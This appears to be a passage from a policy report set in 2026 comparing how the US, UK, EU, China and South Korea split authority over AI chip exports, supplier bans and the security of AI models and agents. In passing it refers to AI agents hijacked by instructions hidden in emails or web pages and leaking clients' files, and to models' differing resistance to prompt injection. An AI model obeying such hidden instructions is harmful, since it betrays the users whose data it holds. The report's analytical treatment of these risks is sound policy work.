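| **Treasury** | Imposes financial sanctions, leads reviews of foreign investment | No specific 2027 request for its new AI clearinghouse | Front company, rented chips and copied model, through sanctions |
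| **Pentagon** | Sets contract terms, excludes risky suppliers | More than $800 billion | Altered server and hijacked agent, in its own systems |
| **National Cyber Director** (White House) | Coordinates cyber policy | $22 million | None directly |
| **Office of Science and Technology Policy** (White House) | Advises the president, reviews agencies' plans | $8 million | None directly |
| **National Security Council** (White House) | Coordinates agencies on the president's behalf | Policy staff capped by law at 200 | None directly |

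The Justice Department mostly acts after the fact, but it brought the smuggling cases, and since June it has been under orders to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

Legal power is strongest in the cases about who gets chips. BIS can refuse a licence, fine the seller and cut off a buyer almost anywhere in the world. More bodies can help in the case of the hijacked agent, but their binding powers mostly cover only the government's own systems. None of them can order a law firm to fix an agent that leaks its clients' files. CAISI's pre-release testing is voluntary. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, sees this as a strength because officials can then look for dangers without holding a model back to extract political concessions.

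The Commerce Department comes closest to covering all five cases because it controls chip exports, can block foreign technology and tests models. But a White House executive order and memorandum, signed three days apart in June 2026, give it a very small role.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* on 2 June 2026. One part, on defending American computer systems against attackers who use AI, gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives for civilian agencies and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including advanced models where appropriate.

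It also gave Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, with help from the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. Companies would join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate who scans which software, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which patches go out first. This is useful when AI systems can find flaws faster than people can fix them. Without coordination, several companies might report the same bug to one overworked maintainer while another program goes unchecked.

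The order doesn't explain why Treasury should run the clearinghouse. CISA already coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, although Treasury has long worked with banks on security. Funding is another difficulty. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing funds and that Treasury made no specific request for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

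A clearinghouse for patches could also handle some hardware problems, such as the firmware flaws NVIDIA's researchers found in server controllers, because firmware is software that its maker can patch. It would be less suited to prompt injection, which may have no patch.

The other part of the order concerns new models, and gives the NSA the central decision. It works like this:

1. Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and other cyber work.
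2. They set a threshold on that test. The NSA's director decides which models cross it and become "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others.
3. A developer may offer the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

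Only cyber ability counts towards the designation, so a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking wouldn't qualify. Commerce's role is to be consulted, through the director of NIST, and the order doesn't mention BIS. BIS therefore had no assigned part in the process for reviewing models like Fable, which it restricted ten days later.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This only prevents officials from citing the section as their authority, and a later clause preserves whatever powers other laws give each department. Commerce relied on export law when it required a licence for Fable, so it didn't breach the order's wording, even if the licence requirement and the order fit together badly as policy. Just Security points out that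 the order invokes no statute that could support mandatory licensing. On that view, the president couldn't have imposed it without such a statute or a new law from Congress, so the disclaimer didn't give up any power he had.

### The memorandum that left out Commerce

The White House addressed NSPM-11, its memorandum of 5 June, to 15 officials, including the secretaries of state, the treasury, war, energy and homeland security, but not the secretary of commerce.

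The memorandum's main tasks fall to defence and intelligence agencies:

- The Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA had 120 days, until 3 October, to write a joint strategy with baseline AI security practices. Homeland Security, Energy and Treasury were to help.
- The NSA's AI Security Center and several departments had the same deadline to form partnerships with companies that want help protecting their models.
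- The president's science adviser and the budget office had 90 days to plan how defence and intelligence agencies will get enough computing power, including high-security data centres.
- The State Department must develop a strategy for working with allies on the foreign AI threats that intelligence agencies identify.
- Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with waivers of up to a year. One of those policies is that no supplier may be able to disable an AI system the military depends on.

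The last task gives the Pentagon another way to handle disputes like the one with Anthropic, which it had designated a supply-chain risk three months earlier.

None of these tasks involves deciding who may buy an American chip. NSPM-11 includes hardware in its definition and gives agencies some hardware to secure and some to acquire, but it leaves out the Commerce Department, which controls hardware exports. The memorandum it rescinded, the Biden (2024) *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, did list the Commerce Secretary.

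This omission could matter less than it seems to. The 2024 memorandum had a broader purpose and also went to the health secretary and the ambassador to the United Nations, whom NSPM-11 leaves out as well. NSPM-11 also applies to agencies that "otherwise serve a national security role", which could include BIS. But NSPM-11 contains no instructions for BIS.

### Who wrote the November chip rule

BIS issued the November 2026 rule on rented chips under a power Congress gave to the Commerce Secretary. But in its press release, BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. BIS gave no reason for the arrangement or for announcing it.

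The White House often coordinates rules privately, but an agency rarely disclaims authorship of a rule it has just published. BIS still has to decide licence applications, answer exporters' questions and defend the rule if someone sues. The rule and the June order, whose analysis BIS attributed to CAISI, were two major decisions within six months for which BIS supplied the legal authority but credited others with part of the reasoning.

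This is encouraging for anyone who wants a single policy, because it shows that the White House can already direct a hardware rule across departments without a new law. Treasury now has a role in chip exports, software vulnerabilities and the review of new models, a wider range than either of the June texts gave any department. But it received these roles one at a time, and nobody has published an account of how they relate. A company that objected to the November rule would have to complain to BIS, which says it didn't write the rule.

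### The unpublished framework for new models

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework for reviewing new models. An official told reporters it was ready, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But the White House wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

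Some secrecy makes sense, since developers could train for a published hacking test and attackers could learn from it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a rough screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. Secrecy also favours companies already involved in the process. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the text released.

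Critics say the arrangement is in effect a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank generally friendly to the technology industry, calls the executive order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Its author predicted this when Trump signed the order, and thought the treatment of Fable and of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had confirmed the prediction. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, makes a similar case from the left.

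The release of GPT-5.6 is good evidence for them. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but on 26 June, while Fable was still offline, it released the model only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and gave officials the list. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad release. OpenAI had agreed to wait, but it had just seen a competitor lose its product overnight.

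The present arrangement still differs from licensing. As far as outsiders can tell, a developer that ignores the framework breaks no law. A licensing statute would also normally set standards, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal, which would protect developers as well as restrain them. Under the present arrangement, a company might be able to refuse, but it can't know the consequences beforehand. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* called the administration's case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy", which seems a slightly better name than licensing because a company can at least read the rules for a licence.

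Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to give the government a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to vote to overturn the decision.

The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary review will miss dangers if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if 30 days is too short. It adds that collecting sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could make those systems a target.

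### How Congress divides the subject

Committees in Congress mostly follow the departments they oversee, so they split AI security along similar lines.

| Subject | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Foreign Affairs | Banking |
| NIST and CAISI | Science, Space and Technology | Commerce, Science and Transportation |
| CISA | Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
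| NSA | Intelligence and Armed Services | Intelligence and Armed Services |
| Pentagon purchasing | Armed Services | Armed Services |

The House also has a select committee on China, which investigates chip smuggling and distillation but can't send bills to the floor itself. Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, founded a caucus on AI safety in November 2026, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). The caucus brings together members of different committees but has no formal power over legislation.

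Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat and the senior member of his party on the House Intelligence subcommittee that oversees the NSA, has backed separate bills on different parts of AI security. In June 2025 he joined a bipartisan bill that would direct the NSA to write a security playbook for protecting American AI (Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation*, 2025). A year later he helped introduce the Cloud Security Act, which covers restricted chips that Chinese customers rent from American cloud companies (same office, *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*, 2026). In September 2026 he introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) presents as a way for businesses and agencies to find unauthorised AI agents on their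 networks. Nine days later he introduced two more bills, one on testing models and one on federal purchases of Chinese models.

Gottheimer clearly cares about chips, models and agents together, but he wrote a separate bill for each. This was sensible because a single bill would need approval from several committees, and the chair of any one could hold it up.

Sponsors also tend to choose the agency they know. Two members of the Intelligence Committee introduced the Senate version of the NSA playbook bill, according to *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, from Sen. Mark Kelly's office. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* summarizes a bill to make AI systems secure and resilient. The summary doesn't mention chip exports, which another committee oversees.

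### Why the defence bill carries so much

Most technology bills never reach a final vote, but Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for more than six decades, so members try to attach their proposals to it. The leaders of the relevant committees agree on the wording, and a provision that the Senate might never have debated alone becomes law as part of the act. The Chip Security Act was taking this route in December 2026.

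Much of the existing law on AI security was passed as part of annual defence acts. The 2019 act contained both the Export Control Reform Act, which is the legal basis for BIS's chip rules, and section 889, which bans Huawei and ZTE equipment in federal contracts. The 2021 act created the National Cyber Director. Congress has therefore already put export and supplier controls in one statute, but it gave them to different officials with different tests, and the two sets of controls still don't work together.

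Making AI security policy through the annual defense bill has drawbacks. Negotiators settle the final text largely in private, and members of Congress usually have to accept or reject the whole bill. Negotiators can also drop a proposal at the last moment, delaying it by a year. In 2025 the Senate's version would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China, but the final act left out that requirement.

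### The American AI Security Act

On the day Trump signed the executive order, Rep. Josh Gottheimer complained that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). He responded with the American AI Security Act, which was introduced on 18 September 2026 together with the China FIREWALL Act, according to his news release, carried by Targeted News Service. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, is the co-sponsor of the American AI Security Act.

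*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to give the NSA full access before release. The agency would examine whether a model could help someone carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The bill goes further than the executive order because the review would be compulsory and would cover more than hacking. The China FIREWALL Act would bar federal agencies from buying or using openly released Chinese models.

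The American AI Security Act uses "security" much as Britain's institute does, to refer to harm that people might do with a model. It would do nothing about the front company or the altered server, and a test of whether a model can help build a weapon doesn't measure whether it obeys instructions hidden in an email. The choice of the NSA is also debatable, because the agency has expertise in hacking but less in biology, where it would probably need help from other departments.

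Other proposals from 2026 would put different bodies in charge:

- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).
- A 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would give CAISI a basis in law, which it now lacks. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CAISI would certify private auditors to check developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.
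- Senators were discussing a power for the Commerce Secretary to demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).
- A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligent AI and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

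These proposals mostly concern what models can do. Only the bill for a new department would clearly put AI policy under one agency. Even that bill presents the department as a police force for the AI industry, so its sponsors would still have to decide whether to move chip licensing out of the Commerce Department.

The American AI Security Act had just been introduced when Mills wrote on 20 September, and none of the earlier bills Mills compared it with had reached a floor vote. Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass by the end of its current term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

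## Who is responsible in the UK, the EU, China and South Korea

Britain, the European Union, China and South Korea also have separate offices for licensing chip exports and for dealing with attacks on AI systems. The four differ more in who can overrule those offices.

| | UK | EU | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who controls chip exports?** | Business department, advised by the foreign and defence ministries | National authorities, using a common EU list | Commerce ministry | Trade ministry, though US rules also cover many Korean chips |
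| **Who judges suppliers?** | Several departments, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre | Mostly member states | Internet regulator, with other ministries | Intelligence service, for government systems |
| **Who handles AI vulnerabilities?** | AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre | National response teams, the EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's AI Office | Industry ministry and internet regulator | Intelligence service, internet security agency and a small AI safety institute |
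| **Who can settle a conflict?** | Prime minister and cabinet committees | Nobody, if it concerns national security | Communist Party leadership | President, through the National Security Office |

### Britain after the technology department

Until July 2026, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran both the AI Security Institute and cybersecurity policy. Then a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department. He moved the institute and AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026), and the cybersecurity policy team to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS).

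Export licensing stayed in the business department, which also gained the unit that screens foreign takeovers. That unit applies a 2021 law that requires buyers to notify the government before acquiring certain companies in sensitive sectors, including AI and computing hardware. One British law therefore already covers makers of both chips and models, but it regulates only who owns the companies and not what their products do.

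The UK's Export Control Joint Unit, which has staff from the business, foreign and defence departments, handles export licences. According to the government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026), the foreign and defence departments assess risks such as diversion, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises on sensitive communications and computer technology. If an adviser recommends refusal, officials from the departments meet to discuss it, but the business secretary makes the decision.

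British cybersecurity specialists therefore have a regular way to influence export decisions. But the NCSC advises on whether a product is too sensitive to export, and nobody in this process asks whether an AI agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page.

Exporters can also ask the unit about a buyer before they apply. In 2025 it answered 9,827 of these enquiries and sent 1,085 letters warning of possible links to weapons of mass destruction or military use. This service might expose a front company that officials already knew about, but it wouldn't help much with a newly registered one.

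Britain has its own export control on chips "most suitable for AI training". In *NTE 2025/06* (2025), the Export Control Joint Unit said it would amend the control's technical limits. Since Britain doesn't manufacture leading AI chips, the control mainly matters for chips designed in Britain or re-exported from it.

No single UK office judges suppliers. In 2022 ministers used a telecoms law, on the NCSC's advice, to order Huawei equipment out of 5G networks by the end of 2027. DCMS now looks after telecoms, while a Cabinet Office unit investigates suppliers to the government. An AI company that sold chips, cloud services and models could have to deal with three departments.

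Britain has relied mostly on advice to address attacks on AI systems. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and covers threats specific to AI, such as poisoned data and indirect prompt injection. DSIT wrote it with the NCSC and submitted it to ETSI, a European standards body, as the basis for an international standard. ETSI published a technical specification in April 2025, so the code can outlast the department that wrote it. The *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026) says the cybersecurity team has moved to DCMS with its staff and funding. The newsletter was still published under DSIT's name in September.

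The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would set binding security rules for data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It had completed committee stage in the House of Lords by mid-September but had not passed by 30 November. In October, the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that ministers would consider using the bill and its wider regime to deal with serious AI incidents and near misses. The NCSC and the AI Security Institute are also working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. If these plans go ahead, an operator could have duties under one regime for both its data centre and its AI incidents.

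The prime minister can settle disputes between these bodies, and Burnham has moved AI policy closer to his own office. He set up an AI Taskforce there, and the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be the taskforce's security adviser. Burnham announced on 30 November that he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

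But export controls have gone to another committee of senior ministers, the National Security Council, which agreed the conclusions of a 2025 review of export controls and emerging technology. The review found the system "agile and effective" but called for departments to work together more closely when they assess such technologies. The same politicians can sit on both committees, so Britain could coordinate its policy without a new law. It would still need officials who notice when a chip decision affects a model decision, and the July changes may have made that harder. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, warns in Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (2026) that the departments taking on DSIT's work may lack the capacity to give it enough attention.

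### Why the EU regulates products but not export licences

The EU's powers come from treaties among its member states. The treaties let it set common rules for products, because 27 different security standards would make it hard to sell a router or an AI system across the single market. But under the same treaties, national security remains the "sole responsibility" of each member state.

The EU and its member states share responsibility for export controls. Trade policy belongs to the EU, so a 2021 regulation sets a common list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commission updates the list, most recently in September 2025. But national authorities decide on each licence, partly because they have the intelligence about buyers and face the diplomatic consequences. If one country has recently refused a licence, another must consult it before approving an essentially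 identical sale, but may still approve it.

EU member states can also add their own export controls. In 2023, after US pressure, the Netherlands began to require export licences for some chipmaking machines sold by the Dutch company ASML. ASML is the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, so a single national government made one of Europe's most important decisions about AI hardware.

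Three EU laws come closer to joining hardware and software:

| Law | What it does | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyber Resilience Act** | Sets security rules for hardware and software products that connect to other devices or networks | In force. Makers have had to report exploited flaws since 11 September 2026; most other duties begin on 11 December 2027 |
| **AI Act** | Requires high-risk AI systems to resist attack, and developers of the most powerful models to secure them | Duties for the most powerful models apply; negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone most high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028 |
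| **Cybersecurity Act revision** | Would let the EU restrict high-risk suppliers in critical sectors | Proposed by the Commission in January 2026 |

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to a server, its firmware and the software installed on it. Manufacturers must assess the risks, supply security updates and keep an inventory of software components. Within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw, they must send a first warning to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Act covers online services that a product needs to work, but generally not AI agents offered only as an online service.

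If a high-risk AI system is also a product under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets its security requirements, the law treats it as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement too, so the manufacturer doesn't have to prove the same thing twice. Manufacturers still shouldn't be able to ignore attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, because the Cyber Resilience Act's preamble lists them among the risks to consider.

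For the most powerful general-purpose models, the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its "physical infrastructure". A developer that protects a model's weights with good software but doesn't control physical access to its servers would not comply. The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers directly and has been able to fine them since August 2026. This is probably the clearest example in the four jurisdictions of one office enforcing both hardware and software security. However, the requirement covers only a few developers, most of them foreign, and doesn't let the office control who can buy chips.

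The proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act would give the EU a larger role in judging suppliers. The EU's current recommendations on 5G equipment, from 2020, leave member states to decide which suppliers to exclude, and they have made very different choices. The proposal would allow the EU to identify countries that pose cybersecurity concerns and restrict their suppliers across 18 critical sectors. Mobile operators would have to remove equipment from high-risk suppliers within three years. The Commission presents this as a single-market measure, but governments that see supplier bans as national security decisions have reason to resist it.

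If two member states disagree about a chip export, the Commission can't overrule either of them. The EU's Court of Justice can decide whether a country has broken EU law, but it can't choose a common security policy. The EU can therefore protect hardware and software together much more easily than it can combine that protection with export restrictions.

### China's common leadership and separate offices

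China looks like the best candidate for a joint policy because the Communist Party has authority over every ministry. Xi Jinping chairs both the party's National Security Commission and its Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, is also the cyberspace commission's office, so the same officials serve the party and the state.

Below that level, the work is divided. The commerce ministry runs export controls, which let China use its position in supply chains to put pressure on others, especially over rare earths and other critical minerals. The UK government lists the ministry as its counterpart in a working group on export controls that met in Beijing in May 2025. The ministry also handles exports of software and know-how. In January 2026 it said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI-agent company founded in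 China, complied with Chinese export rules.

China's internet regulator supervises chatbots and other public AI services. Rules from 2021 require companies to report security flaws in their hardware or software to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. Western researchers worry that Chinese intelligence agencies can exploit the flaws before anyone fixes them. In early 2026 the ministry warned users through its vulnerability platform about insecure installations of OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent.

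China's cybersecurity review is the strongest evidence of a government treating hardware supply chains and software attack surfaces together. The internet regulator leads the review, and its members include the commerce, industry and state security ministries. When an operator of critical infrastructure buys network equipment or services that may affect national security, the reviewers consider both whether someone could use the product to control or disrupt the infrastructure and whether politics or trade disputes could cut off the supply. American policy usually handles these questions in separate programmes. In 2023 the reviewers found that products from the American memory-chip maker Micron posed serious security risks, and the regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them.

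The regulator published no technical details about Micron, and its decision came seven months after Washington imposed sweeping chip controls on China. When it later summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, it had a similar mix of security and industrial motives. A joint review can consider real risks together, but it can also make it hard to tell which risk led to the decision. This hurts China too, because a foreign company can't fix a flaw that nobody has described.

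Shared leadership doesn't remove the conflict between aims either. Chinese laboratories want the best accelerators, while officials who want a domestic chip industry have reason to keep foreign ones out. Xi can decide which aim matters more, but his decision won't make Chinese chips as fast as American ones. Even in China, treating hardware and software together seems to work mainly for large purchases and disputes with foreign companies. There is less sign of it in everyday work, such as checking an agent's permissions, where the party leadership has little to add.

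### South Korea's chips and foreign models

South Korea has unusual power in hardware because Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI accelerator. But it depends on Nvidia for accelerators, and its companies widely use American models. A Korean memory chip can therefore go to Taiwan, become part of an Nvidia accelerator, and return to Korea under American export rules.

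South Korea's trade ministry licenses exports of sensitive goods, but Korean chips are also subject to American export controls, which may matter more to Samsung and SK Hynix. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, including memory made in Korea with American technology. Both companies also need American permission to bring certain equipment into their factories in China.

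On paper, it is clear who settles conflicts in South Korea. CSIS says the president's National Security Office is the "control tower" for threats from AI, and the National Intelligence Service is the lead coordinator. The intelligence service also oversees cybersecurity and checks products that government bodies use. Another agency helps private companies deal with cyberattacks, and the AI safety institute tests models.

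In practice, CSIS researchers found in 2025 that ministries and working groups had unclear roles and worked in parallel. The safety institute had only 14 staff to cover testing, policy research, technology development, standards and international cooperation. Even a well-designed control tower couldn't get much specialist advice from a team that small. Staffing may have changed since then, but the problem would remain if none of the bodies had enough people to give the advice that each could request.

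The researchers want Seoul to strengthen its position in chips and divide other work with allies according to what each does best. That makes more sense than trying to lead at every layer, and it gives Korea some bargaining power. In October 2025, Samsung and SK Hynix signed preliminary agreements to supply memory for OpenAI's data centres. But withholding memory would hurt Korea's two largest chipmakers and would take effect much more slowly than the withdrawal of an American model.

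### What joint policy means for a dependent state

Most countries make neither leading chips nor leading models. Woodward and Rogoyski call these countries "dependent states" and include even Britain, because Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. They cite estimates that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI, and that all 50 of the top-ranked models come from those two countries.

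Their main argument is that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that another government can revoke it. The June 2026 shutdown showed how quickly this can happen. The government of the country that produces the models can also restore access selectively and demand conditions in return, such as limits on cooperation with China. Attackers can keep using openly released models or fraudulent accounts, so a dependent state could lose a defensive tool while its enemies keep a similar one.

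Training a rival model isn't a realistic answer for most countries. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer uses about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models uses 25 to 35 times as much. Building national data centres doesn't bring independence either if they contain imported chips. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects in which about 70 percent had a foreign partner, usually an American one. They recommend buying the forms of control that a smaller state can afford:

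| Form of control | What the state would have | Rough cost | Risk it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Running models** | Domestic computers that run open or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Another country cuts off a model |
| **Data and governance** | Control over sensitive data, and legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly for lawyers and institutions | Foreigners see sensitive data |
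| **National models** | Open models adapted to local languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Foreign companies neglect local needs |
| **Testing and talent** | People who can test, adapt and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | The state can't judge or use what it buys |

Policy on running AI models has to cover both hardware and software. An open model's weights are useless without chips, and Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 accelerators to run it. At about $40,000 for each accelerator and its share of the server, 64 would cost roughly $2.6 million. A $50 million budget would buy about 19 such groups, not counting electricity, buildings and staff. Many governments could afford this, but they would probably have to buy the accelerators from an American company under American export rules.

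They should also buy the chips and store the weights before a crisis. A government that relies on a foreign website to download or run an open model can lose access to that model too. Woodward and Rogoyski note reports in July 2026 that the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open models, which could leave one government able to restrict both a country's main model and its fallback. They recommend keeping an open model within the country, regularly practising the switch to a fallback, and using at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries.

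The fallback creates a security risk that this plan doesn't fully address. Kimi K3 was among the weakest models in Google DeepMind's prompt-injection tests. If a ministry replaced a well-defended American model with Kimi during a shutdown, its agents would keep working but might become much easier to hijack. The ministry could reduce this risk by giving the agents fewer permissions in an emergency, for example by letting them read reports but not send messages. Whoever buys the chips therefore needs to know which model will run on them and what that model can safely do.

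Woodward and Rogoyski consider the objection that June was an aberration because access returned within weeks. They reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. That seems a good enough reason to prepare, but not to spend heavily on a danger that may not recur. They also think a poorer country would almost certainly get more protection from basic cybersecurity, such as patching, than from training a model. Patching also helps whether or not Washington cuts off a country's access.

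Preparation at home can't restore lost access to the best models, so one proposal is for governments to negotiate for access. The suggested terms are published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and a remedy if access ends. Europe could use ASML's machines as leverage in those talks, and South Korea could use its memory chips. A country without such an asset would do better negotiating as part of a group.

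A state that depends on US chips and models has a practical reason to negotiate over them together, because the US Commerce Department has used export law to restrict both. A hospital network could lose access to Claude overnight, or its fallback servers could be held up waiting for a licence, and a promise covering only one would not protect it from the other. The same negotiators can ask for both, even if the engineers who secure the servers and those who secure the agents work in different departments at home.

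## Four ways to join the two in one policy

A government can negotiate over chips and models in one meeting and still run them as separate programmes at home. It could also join them much more tightly, up to having a single agency that licenses accelerators and tests chatbots. The table sets out four designs, from loosest to tightest.

| Design | What it requires | Who must agree | How it could fail |
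|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared definition** | One list of components and harms for every office to use | The offices concerned, or a president who imposes it | Everyone adopts the words and carries on as before |
| **Shared strategy** | Common priorities, with an office, a tool and a deadline for each task | The White House and the departments that hold the tools | Deadlines pass, or a new president drops it |
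| **Linked conditions** | A permission, such as a chip licence, that depends on meeting a security standard | The licensing office, the standards body and often the buyer's government | Nobody checks compliance, buyers go elsewhere, or one repeal removes both halves |
| **Single law or agency** | One statute or office with power over chip sales, suppliers and the security of models | Congress, including committees that would lose control | The office overuses its strongest tool or neglects its harder job |

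The tighter designs depend on the looser ones. For example, BIS can't tie a chip licence to a data centre's security until somebody has defined what makes a data centre secure.

### A shared definition

The United States already has most of a shared definition. Executive Order 14320, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025 to promote exports of American AI, lists five layers for companies to sell abroad as a package: hardware, data pipelines, models, security measures and applications. Less than a year later, NSPM-11 used almost the same list to describe what defence and intelligence agencies should protect.

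A definition can spread easily, but it settles few disagreements about policy. A trade official and an NSA engineer can both find "accelerators" on the list, even though the official is trying to ship them and the engineer is worried about who will receive them.

A common vocabulary would probably help most with incident records. If BIS, CISA and the Pentagon classified incidents the same way, an export investigator who found servers with altered firmware could check whether anyone else had reported the same fault. But the agencies would also have to agree to share their reports.

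Legal definitions become contentious when government powers depend on them. The D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic largely because of how it read the word "manipulate" in a procurement law. If Congress wrote a definition of AI security into a statute that let officials exclude suppliers or restrict models, companies would have good reason to contest every layer it included.

### Three attempts at a shared strategy

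Under a shared strategy, each office keeps its own tools but works from common priorities. The United States has tried some version of this in three documents: National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden signed on 24 October 2024; the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025; and its cyber strategy of March 2026.

| | NSM-25 | AI Action Plan | Cyber strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
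| **Chips and supply chains** | Orders a list of weak points in the AI supply chain, but no new chip export control | Recommends location checks on chips, stronger enforcement and new controls on parts of chipmaking machines | Promises to secure the AI technology stack, including data centres, but sets no rule for chip sales |
| **Models and software** | Orders tests of new models and public guidance on AI vulnerabilities | Recommends a centre for sharing AI threat information, secure design, and incident plans that cover AI | Promises to use AI agents in cyber defence and attack |
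| **What followed** | Tests of two models in late 2024; Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026 | An export programme, and a draft chip rule that BIS withdrew; location checks were still before Congress in December 2026 | Little that outsiders can check against so general a text |

NSM-25 had the most specific instructions. In it, Biden gave the Director of National Intelligence and several departments 180 days to identify critical points in the AI supply chain and the most likely ways for foreign actors to disrupt or compromise them. He also told the committee that reviews foreign investments to consider whether a deal would expose secrets about hardware or training methods.

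On the software side, the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, had 180 days to seek early access to at least two frontier models. The NSA had 120 days to develop a classified test of how well models could help with cyberattacks. Agencies that tested models had to share their results with the institute within 30 days.

Biden left office 88 days after signing, before any of those three deadlines. The institute and its British counterpart did publish tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model in November and December 2024, though Anthropic had released its model two days before the memorandum. The supply-chain list would probably be classified, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone finished it.

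The AI Action Plan contains more than 90 recommendations, but they bind nobody until officials act on them. On the day the plan was released, Trump acted on one by signing Executive Order 14320. The plan recommends that the Commerce and State departments promote American approaches to AI governance abroad. Officials in the National Cyber Director's office have promoted cybersecurity standards too, although CyberScoop notes that the plan doesn't explicitly mention doing so.

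The cyber strategy is harder to assess because it contains little detail. The law firm Goodwin describes it as high-level and thinks it leaves companies mostly responsible for managing their own AI and cyber risks.

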